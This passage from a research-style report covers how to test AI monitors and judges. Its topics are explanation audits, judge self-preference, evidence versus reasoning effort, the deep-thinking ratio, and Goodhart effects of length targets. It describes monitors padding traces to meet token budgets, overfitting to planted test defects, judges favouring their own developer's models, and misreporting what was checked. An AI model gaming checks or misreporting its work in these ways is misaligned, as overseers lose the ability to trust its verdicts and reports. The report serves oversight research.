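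Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them, so its recall greatly overstates how often it understood what was wrong. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules. Stronger models sometimes flagged buggy modules for the wrong reason too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed code that was legal and didn't mention the reset.

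The auditing judges also need checking. Both rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 9 points. They were also given the correct answer, which an operator has only for planted or fully investigated cases. The audit covered only modules that the reviewers had flagged, so it did not test how carefully the reviewers examined the modules they cleared.

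Even an accurate explanation may not account for the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims with evidence on both sides. The judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict. When they wrongly chose one side, their own lists usually contained evidence for the other. This happened less often with two open-weight judges, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. An auditor who read only the lists would have thought the judges fair and thorough. Auditors therefore have reason to check whether the verdict follows from the findings as well as whether the findings are true.

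### Giving the same reviewer better evidence

If a monitor does poorly on these tests, the operator has to decide whether to give it more reasoning or better evidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, compared kinds of evidence while keeping the reviewer fixed. Six models reviewed software patches by GPT-5.4, and hidden tests determined which patches worked. The most common fault was an omission. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to make a database query reject any value other than true or false. Its patch looked right, but the query still accepted 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

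The team first gave reviewers an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and possible gaps, none of which anyone had checked. They then added the results of the official tests. On 122 patches that the team had not used to design the method, the results for three of the six reviewers were:

| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchecked summary | 70% | 75% |
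| Llama 3.1 8B, official test results | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, unchecked summary | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, official test results | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, unchecked summary | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, official test results | 100% | 0% |

All six models except Qwen 2.5 72B improved on both measures. The team also tried other reviewers and more votes from the same reviewer, which takes more computation, but only changing the evidence helped consistently.

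These figures are an upper limit, as Guo and colleagues say, because the official tests also decided which patches counted as faulty, so a reviewer that saw "failed" had the answer. Reliable evidence was harder to produce in a more realistic version, which used tests written by another model and kept only those that failed on the original, unfixed code. This system rejected 76% of faulty patches but also 66% of good ones. Most cases had no decisive test and went to the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. A failed test was fairly good evidence that a patch was faulty (right 82% of the time), but a patch that passed was good only 30% of the time.

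Other studies mostly agree that evidence matters, with some limits. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), showing a judge the source document accounted for the whole 32-point improvement in recall, while precise requirements mainly reduced false alarms. In *ProofPatch* (2026), however, a judge deciding whether formal statements matched their informal versions was right 84.5% of the time by itself and 84.0% with results from a proof checker. The judge already flagged most of what the checker found, so the results added little new information.

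An operator can also require the monitor to cite evidence. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a monitor to give structured judgments with supporting evidence. They report that it balanced missed misbehaviour against false alarms better than other monitors on six of eight types of misleading cue. Citations also make the later checks easier, because an operator can look each one up.

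### Measuring effort inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of effort in a model's internal activity. The best-developed such measure is the deep-thinking ratio, which Chen, Peng and colleagues proposed in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (February 2026). Researchers can extract a provisional prediction of the next token after each layer of a model. The prediction often settles in early layers for easy words such as "and", but it may keep changing until near the last layer for a number after an equals sign.

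For token t in a model with L layers, let p(t, l) be the prediction after layer l. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between each layer's prediction and the final one, D(t, l) = JSD(p(t, L), p(t, l)). JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
2. Find the first layer where this distance is 0.5 or less. This is the layer where the token settles.
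3. Count the token as deep-thinking if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the stack (layer 0.85 × L, rounded up, or later).

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of output tokens that settle only in a model's late layers. In a model with 36 layers, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. If 90 of 600 tokens count, the ratio is 0.15.

The team tested eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions. The ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for token count. Token count is also informative, because scoring shorter outputs higher would give a correlation of +0.594. The ratio's advantage is therefore under 0.1.

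The correlations are also higher than they would be for single outputs, because the team sorted outputs into five groups by their ratio and compared the groups' average accuracy, which removes most of the variation between individual answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations between 0.20 and 0.37 for another internal measure, TokenProbe. These appear to be based on individual answers, so they may be a better guide to how much such a measure reveals about one trace.

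A further experiment supports using the ratio to choose between attempts at the same question. On one mathematics competition, a majority vote among GPT-OSS-120B's attempts was right 94.7% of the time when it included only the half with the highest ratios, compared with 92.7% when it included all attempts and 87.3% when it included only the shortest half. But the team calculated those ratios from only the first 50 tokens of each attempt, and using the whole output did no better. A monitor has hardly begun to discuss the evidence after 50 tokens, so a ratio calculated that early can't measure how much of the evidence the monitor examined.

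Chen, Peng and colleagues didn't test the ratio on monitors, and it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model usually lack. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) took internal measurements from 41 judges. The earliest layer at which changing a judge's activations could reverse its verdict was at a median of 58% of the model's depth. This helps locate where a verdict forms but doesn't measure effort.

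### What happens when length becomes a target

Once operators reward or require long traces, length becomes an even worse sign of care. Developers can train a model to meet a token budget, much as they train it to respond to an effort setting. For example, training could reward each correct verdict and subtract a little for every token short of 2,000. A monitor that needs 300 tokens to reach the right verdict would score best by adding 1,700 tokens that don't change the verdict, perhaps by restating the task or listing the file names again. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

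Mahmud's benchmark shows how little added length can achieve. Three models reviewed the same modules with four output formats, which varied the order of verdict and reason and whether the reason had to trace the circuit step by step. The table gives accuracy and the median number of tokens:

| Output format | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 69.7% (83) | 71.9% (100) | 78.9% (95) |
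| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 67.1% (238) | 68.9% (315) | 80.7% (305) |
| Short reason, then verdict | 77.6% (110) | 81.6% (105) | 85.1% (139) |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 86.0% (271) | 83.8% (302) | 90.4% (315) |

Adding a step-by-step trace after the verdict roughly tripled the output, with no clear benefit. The two formats with a full trace were about equally long, but accuracy was 10 to 19 points higher when the trace came first. Some of that gain came from fewer rejections overall, as with GPT-4.1 mini. Even so, the two formats would count as equally thorough under a rule that required only 200 tokens.

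A longer trace before the verdict doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) prevented models from ending their reasoning when they normally would have. For most models, this barely changed how often they complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. With extra reasoning, gpt-oss-20b complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. The experiment didn't test models as monitors, and it lengthened their reasoning during use rather than through training.

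Other tests can become targets too. If a developer trains a monitor on the planted defects that the operator uses to test it, the monitor may learn to recognise those defects and little else. Operators should keep the test cases out of training and replace them regularly. They should also require a minimum recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of a minimum reasoning length.

| Claim about the monitor | Test | Evidence so far |
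|---|---|---|
| More effort improves its verdicts | Same cases at two effort settings, with the same false-positive rate | In Mahmud's benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3 of 114 bugs with thinking and 4 without, too small a difference to interpret |
| Its verdict depends on the evidence | Change a decisive item, then an irrelevant one | Chen, Chen and colleagues found that seven judges responded to 32% of decisive edits |
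| It finds misconduct by itself | Planted defects among ordinary sessions | Mahmud's reviewers missed 5.6% of real bugs and 1.8% of artificial ones |
| It checked what it says it checked | Compare its report with logs and files | Lei and Lei could not confirm 4 of 10 fixes in the file named |
| It flags cases for the right reason | Audit its explanations against known answers | Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained 41% of buggy modules |
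| It thought hard | Deep-thinking ratio | Chen, Peng and colleagues tested it on mathematics and science, not on monitors |
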